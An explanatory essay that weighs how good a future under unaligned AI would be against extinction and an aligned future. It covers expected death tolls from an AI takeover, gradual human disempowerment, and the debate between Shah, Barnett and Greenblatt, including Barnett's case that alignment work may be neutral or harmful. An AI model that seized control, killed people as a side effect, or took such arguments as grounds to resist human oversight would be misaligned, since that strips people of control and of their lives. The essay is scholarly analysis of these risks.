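# How good is a future with unaligned AI, compared with extinction and with an aligned future?

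## The three outcomes and how their values are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform people at nearly all the work of running a civilisation. The long-term future could then go in three broad directions. In an *aligned future*, people keep control, either directly or through AI systems that act as people wish. In an *unaligned future*, AI systems that are not trying to do what people want gain lasting control. In *extinction*, humanity dies out and no AI civilisation continues after it.

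Researchers disagree about whether an unaligned future would fall between extinction and an aligned future in value, and if so, where. Some think it would be barely better than extinction, while others expect it to be roughly as good as what people would have made for themselves. The answer affects how much effort should go into aligning AI, rather than into preventing pandemics that could kill everyone or improving the societies people would build if they stayed in charge. An aligned future may not be ideal, since people in control can still waste their opportunities or treat each other cruelly.

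### Dying, losing control, and the end of intelligent life

Much public discussion of AI risk uses "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but these people may not all have the same disaster in mind. A survey by the research group AI Impacts has a similar problem. It asked AI researchers, in one question, for the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but their answers don't show how many were thinking of extinction and how many of disempowerment.

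Other surveys count only deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. That figure would not include a takeover in which nobody died.

*Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom from a list ordered by severity. Near the mild end, an AI takes control without bloodshed and blocks human settlement of space, while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. That is far too few people to generalise from, but it shows that the word means different things even within one small community.

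Mass death, human loss of control over the future, and the end of intelligent life don't always happen together. A war could kill enormous numbers of people but leave survivors who rebuild and stay in control. An AI could take the rest of the galaxy and leave people the Earth, in which case they would survive but lose control. An AI could also kill every human and then build a civilisation of its own, so that intelligent life continued. Katja Grace (2023), in *Will AI end everything?*, separated the question of whether AI will kill everyone from that of who gets to shape the long-term future, and was mostly interested in the second.

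The last of these cases needs care with definitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, count an outcome as extinction when the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. That works for their purposes. Here it would beg the question, because whether a lethal takeover counted as extinction would then depend on whether the AI's civilisation had any value. So "extinction" below means that no AI civilisation follows, good or bad, and a takeover that kills everyone belongs among the unaligned futures. (Another species or an alien civilisation might later use what humanity left behind, which affects how bad extinction is.)

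"Unaligned" also needs defining, because it sounds like a moral judgment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives, so an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if they were trying to buy what the person wanted. By the same definition, an AI that serves a sadist is aligned with the sadist, and an AI that defies its owner to prevent cruelty is unaligned. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI that is unaligned with its operator may therefore have good or bad aims of its own.

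### How many people a takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2025) guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about half of the people then living die in expectation, and literal extinction is about 25% likely. He thinks the common assumption that a takeover means everyone dies is implausible. He counts some things other than biological death as death, such as rewiring a person's mind without consent until someone very different is left. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

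Greenblatt accepts that if the AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Factories and power plants expanding at full speed could boil the oceans or strip the Earth for material. But sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival would therefore spare them.

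Greenblatt puts the chance of at least this slight motive at perhaps 85%. An AI might pick up some concern for people in training, or other parties who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later, might pay it to keep them alive. If the AI has a slight motive, there is still about a 20% chance that it is not enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, rival AIs might be racing for resources, or the AI might never act on so small a priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep people alive. A stronger motive, which Greenblatt thinks is perhaps 30% likely, improves the odds a little.

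After these adjustments, industrial expansion contributes about 15 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and the possibility of an AI that actively wants humans dead adds about 4. The takeover itself adds roughly another 5, since killing people may be the easiest way to win or hold on to power. This danger is greater when the AI is weaker and less sure of winning. In the worlds without extinction, about 35% of people still die on average, which brings total expected deaths to around half of all people. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages deserve little trust. The cost comparison is more reliable, because its conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand.

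The comparison does not help people, however, if the AI does not care about them at all, and opponents focus on this case. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an indifferent AI would enclose or dismantle the sun, freezing the Earth, and would also burn the biosphere for fuel, since it could do both. It would also have a motive to remove humans, the only species known to be able to build a rival superintelligence. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment. An AI with a faint attachment to humanlike things might also satisfy it with an improved imitation instead of preserving humans.

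In the comments, Christiano replied that a trillionth of human resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more on things they barely care about. Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, and thought war between AIs was the most likely cause, because a few days' head start can decide a war even if it gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole. Soares's view has changed little. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still describes everyone's death as overwhelmingly more likely.

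In a *Shortform* post on LessWrong, John Clark Levin (2026) doubts that the death toll would fall in the middle of Greenblatt's range. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. Levin therefore expects either few people or nearly everyone to die, with about 89% dying on average if a takeover happens.

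The disagreement depends mainly on how an AI's motives form, which nobody has observed in a system able to take over the world. Greenblatt and Christiano have the stronger argument about how much an AI would give up to keep people alive. It is much less certain whether an AI would have even a small motive to spare people, and whether that motive would apply to actual people rather than to a substitute. Both also say that the death toll makes little difference to how they set priorities. Even a takeover that spares everyone alive determines what happens to the rest of the accessible universe.

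### Losing control without a coup

An AI-run future could also arrive slowly, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

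Suppose AI then does the work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that use AI. Wages fall, so people have less influence as customers. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on influencing law and public opinion.

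Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever because they own capital or receive a basic income, but almost all economic activity serves ends unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities, and this could plausibly end in human extinction.

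Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the machines would not keep people in control, because AI labour would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for owners to oversee, and some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. The whole argument depends on this forecast about oversight. Shareholders have kept a good deal of control while relying on managers whose work they cannot follow in detail, but those managers have been human and replaceable by other humans.

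People could lose control of the future by this slow route even if each AI system were aligned with its designers' intentions. If AI systems together end up steering the world against human wishes, the result still counts as an unaligned future. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with people and mostly keeping their agreements, so the 50% and 25% figures leave out much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The AIs in charge at the end might also differ, because a coup would favour systems good at seizing power, while a slow handover would favour whatever markets and governments had rewarded.

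### The value ratio

To say how good the unaligned future is, one needs a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill build theirs out of gambles. On their definition a near-best future is over twice as good as some other future if a coin-flip between the near-best future and extinction is better than having the other future for certain. The same device can place the unaligned future (U) relative to extinction (E) and the aligned future (A). Writing V for the value of an outcome, the *value ratio* is

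r = (V(U) − V(E)) / (V(A) − V(E))

Extinction scores 0 on this scale and the aligned future scores 1. The formula works only if the aligned future is better than extinction, which most people in this debate take for granted.

If getting U for certain is as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of E, then V(U) = 0.1 V(A) + 0.9 V(E). Subtracting V(E) from both sides gives V(U) − V(E) = 0.1 (V(A) − V(E)), so r = 0.1. Someone who values the outcomes this way should choose U over the lottery if the chance of A is 9%, and the lottery if it is 11%.

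If the unaligned future is worse than extinction, no lottery between A and E can match it, so extinction has to be the certain option instead. If E for certain is exactly as good as a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of U, then with V(E) = 0 and V(A) = 1, 0 = 1/3 + (2/3) V(U), so V(U) = −1/2 and r = −0.5. In general, if the gamble is exactly as good as extinction when the chance of A is q, r = −q/(1 − q). This ratio has no lower bound. If it took a 99% chance of A to offset a 1% chance of U, r would be −99.

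The ratio can also exceed 1. If getting the aligned future for certain is only as good as a coin flip between U and E, then r = 2.

All this assumes that a moral view can consistently rank any two prospects. Some moral views can't, which is one of several objections to using a ratio. V(U) is an average over many possible unaligned futures, weighted by probability. An r of 0.1 might therefore mean that every unaligned future is a tenth as good as the aligned one, or that an unaligned future has a 90% chance of being worthless and a 10% chance of being as good as the aligned one.

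A high r also does not by itself mean that the unaligned future is good, because it may reflect a low estimate of the aligned future's value as much as a high estimate of the unaligned future's. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future at the top of their scale, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe may be less than 10% as good as that. If the aligned future scores 0.1 on this scale and the unaligned future scores 0.05, then r = 0.5, even though neither achieves more than a tenth of the value that was possible.

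V also depends on a moral theory. Under *total utilitarianism*, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it. The eight billion people alive today are then a tiny part of what is at stake, because a civilisation spread over many galaxies could hold vastly more lives, and happy AI minds count just as happy humans do. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter for their effect on particular people, and creating new happy people does not in itself make things better, so the death toll becomes central. If half of everyone alive died in a takeover and the other half lived as well as they would have in an aligned future, r would be around 0.5 on such a view, whether the galaxies were later filled with happy lives or left empty.

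Four main views of r have defenders. The first is that r is close to 0, so losing the future to unaligned AI is about as bad as extinction. MacAskill, for example, groups extinction and misaligned takeover together as "roughly zero-value futures". The second is that r may be close to 1, because an unaligned civilisation could be about as good as a human one. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) defends this possibility on utilitarian grounds. A reader of Barnett who is pessimistic enough about humans might put r above 1. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, makes a similar comparison for AIs that pursue the good, in which handing over to them only has to be better than a default future that is itself likely to be far from the best.

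The third view is that r depends on which AI takes our place. Christiano calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if it would be good to hand it the future. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* reports that Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI. The fourth view is that r could be below 0, because an AI civilisation might cause so much suffering, or harm others so much, that an empty universe would be better.

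## The view that an unaligned AI future would be worth almost nothing

An AI could waste the future without being cruel. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that a mind could share nearly all human values and still fill the universe with almost nothing good. If he is right, r is close to 0 for nearly every AI that fails to inherit human values in detail, including those that come close.

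### How a small omission could cost nearly everything

People value many things, such as pleasure, discovery, friendship and variety, and they want their experiences to be of something real. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have every human value except one. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay the best experience it could find until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel it had found the perfect lover without having met anyone. A mind that lacked only concern for conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

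On this view, any one of several omissions like these would be enough to ruin the future, though not every omission would. Yudkowsky compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted.

On this view, most capable minds would explore when it helped them reach their goals, but few would want novelty for its own sake, so few would get bored. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to explore for a while, because it might find a better way to reach the goal. Once further searching is unlikely to be worth the effort, the AI should settle on the best option it has found and repeat it. People keep wanting new things after that point because they happened to evolve a taste for novelty itself.

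We also shouldn't expect a superintelligence to notice the omission and correct it. It would judge any change to its values by the values it already had, and those would give it no reason to add boredom. Once the people who would have objected had lost power, there would be no pressure to restore it.

### What the mathematical versions prove

Several researchers have turned the argument into theorems, which help show how much it depends on its assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world that all compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes. As long as a neglected attribute is above its minimum, the robot can score higher by taking resources from it. So if the process settles, every neglected attribute ends up at its minimum.

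How much value this destroys depends on how the attributes combine. In one of their examples, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best the designer can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. This is 71% of the achievable value, even though the goal omits half of what the designer cares about. If value were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, the same change would reduce it from 625 to zero.

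Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their proof assumes that a neglected attribute can fall low enough and that gains elsewhere can only partly make up for the fall. So having many values isn't enough to make value fragile. The values must also depend on one another or be able to fall very far. Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve dependence, since a lifetime of novelty is worth little if nobody is conscious to experience it.

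An AI could also care about all the right attributes and still go wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers AIs that value everything people value but trade those things off at different rates. For example, a restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues find that the worst outcome such an AI could bring about is the one people like least among the efficient states, meaning those in which no attribute can rise without another falling. The outcome can't be worse than that because such an AI never wastes resources outright.

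Another of their results looks much bleaker. Even if training guarantees that the AI's values match human values to within any tolerance you like, in all but a tiny fraction of possible states, there is always some set of values that passes this test and leads to the worst possible outcome. One example is a copy of human values with a narrow spike added at the state people like least, so that the AI likes it best. Cross and colleagues point out that the spike is unnatural, and that they have proved only that such values exist. Knowing how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces, which nobody has. The theorems also describe what happens as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit. A weaker optimiser, or one that didn't push a single goal to its extreme, might never reach the spike.

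Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about what is likely. They study a very capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes, in a world where the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to the designer. In this world, an untrained robot is harmless because it just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal can rearrange the world and will almost certainly make it worthless. The designer could prevent this by building their preferences into the goal, but that would take an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount also prevents it, and can even produce good results from the same flawed goal.

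This supports a low r if the AI that takes over is a powerful maximiser whose goal contains little information about human values. But Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes are nearly worthless, and that assumption is much of what the two sides dispute. People also disagree about whether a system trained on most of what humanity has written would have too little information about what humanity wants, or would have enough but not act on it.

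### How Soares ranks humans, aliens and AI

Soares is as pessimistic about what an AI would do with the universe as about human survival. In an essay that Rob Bensinger helped to write, Soares sorted possible futures into seven classes and estimated how likely each would be under different rulers. In one scenario, which Soares considers unrealistic, people get by forever without building superintelligence. For that scenario, Soares gave the first six classes odds of 1:5:7:5:14:1 and the last class almost no chance. The table converts these odds to percentages.

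| Class | What it means | Chance if people never build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 15% |
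| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

The scores here are low mainly because Soares expects that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose most of what they could have had to someone stronger, rather than because he has a low opinion of people. He gives a 50% chance that an alien species defeats them, 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and 20% that people stay in control. Much of the 42% for "unconscious meh" presumably comes from the alien-built AI.

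Soares thinks people would do drastically better if they built a superintelligence and aimed it at what they would ideally want. He thinks a random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem would probably produce something pretty good or meh, which would be far better than an empty universe and far worse than that human future. If people build a superintelligence without solving alignment, he expects "unconscious meh" by default, with the reachable universe turned into endless copies of some tiny, pointless structure.

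Aliens rank above AI here because evolution would have shaped them too. On Soares's account, human kindness arose in creatures that depended on others outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate the exact advantage of every favour, and became intelligent too quickly for natural selection to reduce their kindness. Some aliens will have had a similar history, unlike an AI that engineers train to be good at tasks.

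Soares also regards consciousness as an accident of this history, and uses a thought experiment to argue that steering the world does not require it. In the thought experiment, a time machine performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips, and rewinds to try again if it hasn't. The machine has no thoughts, but anyone in its world would see events lead to paperclips as if a brilliant planner were directing them. Soares is about 90% confident that if we made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 in 100 of them would be conscious.

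The time machine shows that powerful optimisation without experience is possible in principle. It is much weaker evidence about AIs that get their results by modelling the world, planning and reflecting on themselves, since it does none of these. Soares's remaining 10% of doubt also matters, because r is an average over possible futures. Soares accepts that good outcomes from misaligned AI would be more common if consciousness turned out to be common. If AI futures were half as good as aligned ones in that tenth of cases and worthless otherwise, r would be 0.05, all of it from the possibility that Soares is wrong. This is low, but well above the near-zero value that the picture of a wasteland suggests. Soares calls the estimates rough and off-the-cuff, so they are too imprecise to show whether r is 0.05 or 0.0005.

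### Why an open mind does not make the AI's future good

Yudkowsky and Soares both say they would welcome a galaxy full of minds nothing like ours, with pleasures and projects we couldn't understand. They deny that we would get such a galaxy by giving up control of the future. So although their view may seem narrow-minded, they don't call a future worthless just because its inhabitants don't share our tastes.

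Delight in strange minds is a value that some people hold, but Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximiser doesn't. It takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and a wonderfully alien civilisation appears only if somebody in power wants one. When even the most tolerant people imagine an alien future they would be happy with, they usually assume, without noticing, that its inhabitants feel things, learn, choose, and don't repeat one moment forever.

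Soares makes the point with a story about ant-like aliens about to wipe out a weaker species, the Fuzzies. Someone who cares about all sentient beings should care about the ants too, but shouldn't care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ants, who have no compassion for them. Caring about everyone therefore means disagreeing with those who don't, and it isn't the same as giving equal weight to every possible goal. Soares adds that "cosmopolitan value" is a short phrase for a complicated set of demands, so it is as easy to get wrong as any other human value.

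Soares holds that no standard of value exists apart from the one that human minds point to. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because someone who believes in objective moral truths can also agree that paperclips are worthless and that an AI might know the truth about morality without being motivated to act on it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that tolerance obliges us to welcome whatever AI does. It doesn't establish what an AI would do, and for that the argument still relies on the claims about evolution, training and consciousness. Soares's definitions also lower the estimate. In the essay, "misaligned" means not aimed at what people would ideally want, so an AI that ended up with those ideals by luck doesn't count as misaligned. Christiano's definition of "unaligned" includes a disobedient AI with excellent ideals, and such cases raise the average.

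### Shah's toy model

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a simpler case in a discussion with Matthew Barnett, whose defence of unaligned AI appeared in the previous section. Shah doesn't assume that the AI wants to make paperclips, and he allows that it may think about morality in the same general terms as people do.

Suppose a million value systems are possible for someone with those general moral concepts, and people hold a random sample of a thousand, including yours. In an aligned future, each of the thousand has equal influence, so yours gets a weight of 1/1,000.

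An unaligned AI's values are a fresh sample from the same million. If the AI has S value systems, the chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000. If it is there, it gets 1/S of the influence. Multiplying the two gives

(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

so your expected weight is one in a million however many value systems the AI has. If a future is worth as much to you as the weight your values have in it, r = 0.001.

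The gap arises because you know that people hold your values, being a person who holds them, whereas the AI would hold them only by chance. Its size depends on the numbers Shah happened to choose. In general, r is the number of value systems that people hold divided by the number that are possible, so if people held half of the million possible systems, r would be 0.5.

The model also assumes that the AI's values are independent of ours. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training copies the whole human sample into the AI. Your expected weight under AI is then about 1/10,000, and r is about 0.1. This modest chance of copying contributes far more than the random draw does. Shah acknowledged the assumption, and offered the model only to show why, other things being equal, redrawing values looks bad to somebody who already has some. Shah said that how worried to be in a real case depends on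 how strongly the old and new values correlate.

A less obvious assumption is that resources are worthless to you when someone with different values controls them. If they are instead worth 1% of what they would be worth under your control, an aligned future is worth 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011, and an unaligned one about 0.010, so r is roughly 0.91. If they are worth only 0.1% as much, r is about 0.5. The very low r therefore requires that you place almost no value on what other people would do with resources, as well as on what the AI would do with them. In that case, even an aligned future under human control is worth only about a thousandth of what it would be worth if you controlled all the resources.

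People might do better than this by trading. Ryan Greenblatt suggested in the same discussion that people who want vast computing power for moral ends could buy it cheaply from people who mostly want status, because the status-seekers would bid for land on Earth or the prettiest stars instead. A small group could then shape most of the universe, which would make the aligned future better by that group's standards. An AI future would be as good by those standards only if some of the AIs shared the group's aims.

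### Would the same reasoning condemn our grandchildren?

Barnett replied that nobody knows the values of the next generation of humans either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, and it could presumably fade again. If it would be a disaster for AIs to replace our values with unpredictable new ones, then the ordinary succession of human generations should look like a slower disaster. Barnett argued that anyone who really feared this should try above all to keep the people now living alive, because they hold the present values.

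Shah agreed that a future generation would be very bad if it gloried in war and slavery and could impose those values on the whole reachable universe. But Shah expected future people's values to resemble ours more than an unaligned AI's would, because future people will share much more of our background. Values need not be genetic for this to hold, since a value can suit many different human cultures and still not suit a culture of AIs. For the same reason, Shah was fairly relaxed about genetically engineered humans and people who had uploaded their minds to computers. Shah also thought that spreading your values would preserve them much better than keeping everyone alive would.

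Shah has the stronger argument here, because someone can object to a large, sudden change in values without objecting equally to a small, gradual one. But shared background comes in degrees, and an AI that learned from human books and conversations has some of it too. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* relies on this when it predicts that AI preferences will be similar, though not identical, to those in the human data. Shah's appeal to shared background therefore answers the generational objection but undermines the assumption that an AI's values would be independent of human values. The remaining question is how much of the human background AIs retain through training, and the behaviour of real models offers some evidence on this.

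### If the values that matter are simple

Barnett also distinguished the values that people now hold from an impartial utilitarian concern for well-being. A change could overturn people's current values without doing any harm by utilitarian standards. Of Yudkowsky's three examples of losing everything, only the universe without consciousness is a catastrophe for a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter. A universe that replays one superb experience forever is close to ideal by that standard, and the mind with the imaginary lover is also doing very well.

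The AI still has to supply that ingredient. Barnett argued that "create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might reach, much as different civilisations might each think of building pyramids. Shah replied that simplicity alone doesn't explain why some humans are utilitarians, since they also feel pleasure and pain and empathise with others. It is unclear whether an AI would do either. In current training methods, for instance, the reward or error signal changes the network from outside, and the network never receives it as something it could experience. Shah gave perhaps a 20% chance that the capacity for pleasure and pain met a need that evolved brains have and AIs lack, and called that number very made-up.

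Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might create ones that you value much less than those you would choose. Greenblatt guessed that two agents could both try to maximise good experience, yet each produce 100 times less value by the other's standards from the same amount of computing power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unaligned AI devotes as much of its resources to good experiences as people would, and that its future is otherwise worthless. Then r is 0.2 if the AI's idea of a good experience matches yours, but 0.002 if Greenblatt's factor of 100 applies. The chance that an AI shares a simple value like this therefore makes its future much better only if the AI also agrees with you about which minds to build and what they should feel.

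Barnett and Shah disagreed partly because they had different AIs in mind. Barnett was thinking of systems that developers had trained to be useful and humanlike, and that differed from their users roughly as employees differ from their employers. Shah said a hopeful view of those systems might well be right, but would amount to saying "we were pretty successful with alignment". Shah also agreed that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could be negative, but still expected unaligned AIs to be less utilitarian than people on average. An r very close to 0 is most plausible if the AI pursues one alien goal as hard as it can and the person judging the future has values with many interdependent parts. It is much harder to defend for a hedonist who expects the AI in charge to be conscious and to have learned its idea of happiness from us.

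## The view that it could be about as good as a human future

Total utilitarians give no special weight to human preferences, so they don't consider a universe of flourishing AIs worse just because people wanted something else. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024) starts from this point. Alignment changes what AIs want, but AIs that run the world will probably get what they want whether or not they are aligned. Aligning them with human preferences therefore doesn't obviously add any well-being.

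Barnett draws a fairly modest conclusion from this. For a total utilitarian, alignment work has very uncertain value and is plausibly about neutral. It would be exactly neutral if r were 1 and harmful if r were higher, and Barnett put the chance that it is harmful above 30%, maybe above 40%. (He thinks alignment is clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares mainly about people now alive or about the survival of the species.)

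Barnett accepts that the argument would be much weaker if alignment made conscious beings more likely to fill the future. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious themselves or to want to create other conscious beings. Barnett spends most of the utilitarian part of the essay arguing that neither possibility gives the aligned future much of an advantage.

### Why unaligned AIs might be conscious

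Barnett suspects that many people see little value in a future with unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser, but an AI that wants paperclips could also feel satisfaction when it makes them. A person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler in itself than a desire for paperclips, and utilitarians still count the owner's pleasure. Preference utilitarians value the satisfaction of preferences, so on their view the AI might not even need to be conscious.

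Evolution seems to have produced consciousness more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with us was a flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Barnett also notes that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, which a machine could copy, and rely little on anything found only in living things. Developers would train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same data, so it is hard to see why only the aligned ones would be conscious.

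The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shah's doubt about whether AIs need pleasure and pain applies only to minds that didn't evolve. An evolved brain, whether ours or an octopus's, has to learn and act at the same time and in the same place, whereas AI developers can separate learning from acting. But this doesn't affect Barnett's point that aligned and unaligned AIs share their training, so if AIs of the usual kind can't feel, aligned ones can't either.

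### Whether people are more utilitarian than AIs

Some people would like to fill the universe with happy lives, and aligned AIs would help them do it. Barnett thinks this matters little because so few people want it. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals. Many common values also conflict with this goal. People want to keep wild places wild, even if data centres built there could run immense numbers of happy minds, and no country has tried the radical measures to raise birth rates that a strict total utilitarian might recommend. AIs that didn't share these values might produce more well-being than people would.

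Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, had already predicted that people with aligned AI would use it mostly to consume more. In the US data he cites, only 3.1% of household spending went to voluntary gifts and charity. Most people also keep eating meat, even though many privately dislike the suffering involved. Barnett thinks people might well accept AI suffering too if AIs that could suffer were more productive.

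AIs would also learn moral concepts from the human writing they are trained on, and Barnett guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person.

Shah answered by reversing several of these arguments. An AI might lack our attachment to wilderness, but it might also lack our wish for others to be happy, in which case its indifference to wilderness wouldn't make the future better by utilitarian standards. It might care more than people do about reproducing, or it might care less, given that a large majority of people have at least one child. Barnett replied that the cases aren't really symmetrical. Still, Shah's reversals show that the low level of utilitarianism in humans is not by itself a reason to expect a higher level in AIs.

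### Minds that the economy would create anyway

If hardly anyone sets out to create happy minds, their number will depend on cost. A company that needs a billion AI workers will use conscious ones only if they do the job more cheaply than unconscious ones. Barnett expects these costs to be much the same whoever is in charge, so both futures should contain similar numbers of conscious workers.

He later said that the argument didn't depend on these workers. His main point was that a utilitarian would see little difference between AIs consuming things and people consuming things. The AI future might even be better, because alignment could leave a small human population extremely rich, while unaligned AIs might be far more numerous and individually poorer.

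A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every doubling of a being's resources above a bare minimum adds one point of well-being. Ten billion people with 1,024 times the minimum get 10 points each, or 100 billion points in total. The same resources could instead support 2.56 trillion AIs with four times the minimum. Each AI would get only 2 points, but the total would be 5.12 trillion, about 51 times as much.

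The example assumes that the AIs are conscious and that they choose to exist in large numbers. Greenblatt doubted the second assumption, since the number of AIs would depend on complicated details of what they wanted. A single system that controlled a galaxy might see no reason to share it with trillions of others. A small human population also would not prevent people from creating trillions of happy AIs if some of them wanted to.

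### Making good lives on purpose

Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett mainly because he expects the vast majority of value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, rather than from minds that run the economy. He thinks only a tiny fraction of the available computing power would go towards running the economy, and only part of that fraction would involve minds that matter morally. Those minds would also have little well-being for their size, because any feelings they had would be a by-product of work such as designing computer chips. A mind built to have a wonderful life could devote all its computation to that.

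Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. People in an aligned future use 1 unit to make the best lives they can and 99 units for everything else. If each ordinary unit produces 1 point of well-being as a by-product and the deliberate unit produces 1,000, the total is 1,099 points. The deliberate 1% of resources then produces about 91% of the value. (The two parts would be equal if the deliberate unit produced 99 points.)

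An unaligned future with just as many ordinary conscious minds, but nobody trying to create good lives, would be worth 100 points, which gives an r of about 0.09. So even if Barnett is right that the AI economy would contain as much conscious experience as the human one, the AI future would still lose most of the value.

The AIs might also use 1% of their resources for good experiences. Greenblatt guesses that there could be a 100-fold gap between two agents' ideas of good experience. The agents might disagree about which systems are conscious, or about whether a billion copies of one blissful moment are better than a single long and varied life. With a gap that large, each unit the AIs deliberately used for good experiences would be worth 10 points to us instead of 1,000. The AI future's total would rise only from 100 to 109, and r would be about 0.10.

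But an AI might also be far more single-minded than we are. If a utilitarian AI with strange taste used all 100 units for its own idea of good experience, at 10 points each, it would produce 1,000 points and r would be about 0.91. It would do nearly as well as people who have the right taste but spend only 1% of their resources on it.

The 100-fold gap can also exist between people. If other people's idea of a good life is as far from yours as the AI's is, their deliberate unit is also worth only 10 points to you, and r goes back to 1. Greenblatt avoids this result because he expects thoughtful people to reach similar views after long reflection, and expects to agree less with AIs. Barnett thinks such hopes about human reflection are largely unconnected to how people actually behave. Greenblatt can point out that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they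 call altruism, but that is weak evidence about whether they would agree on which minds to create.

### Does selfish happiness count?

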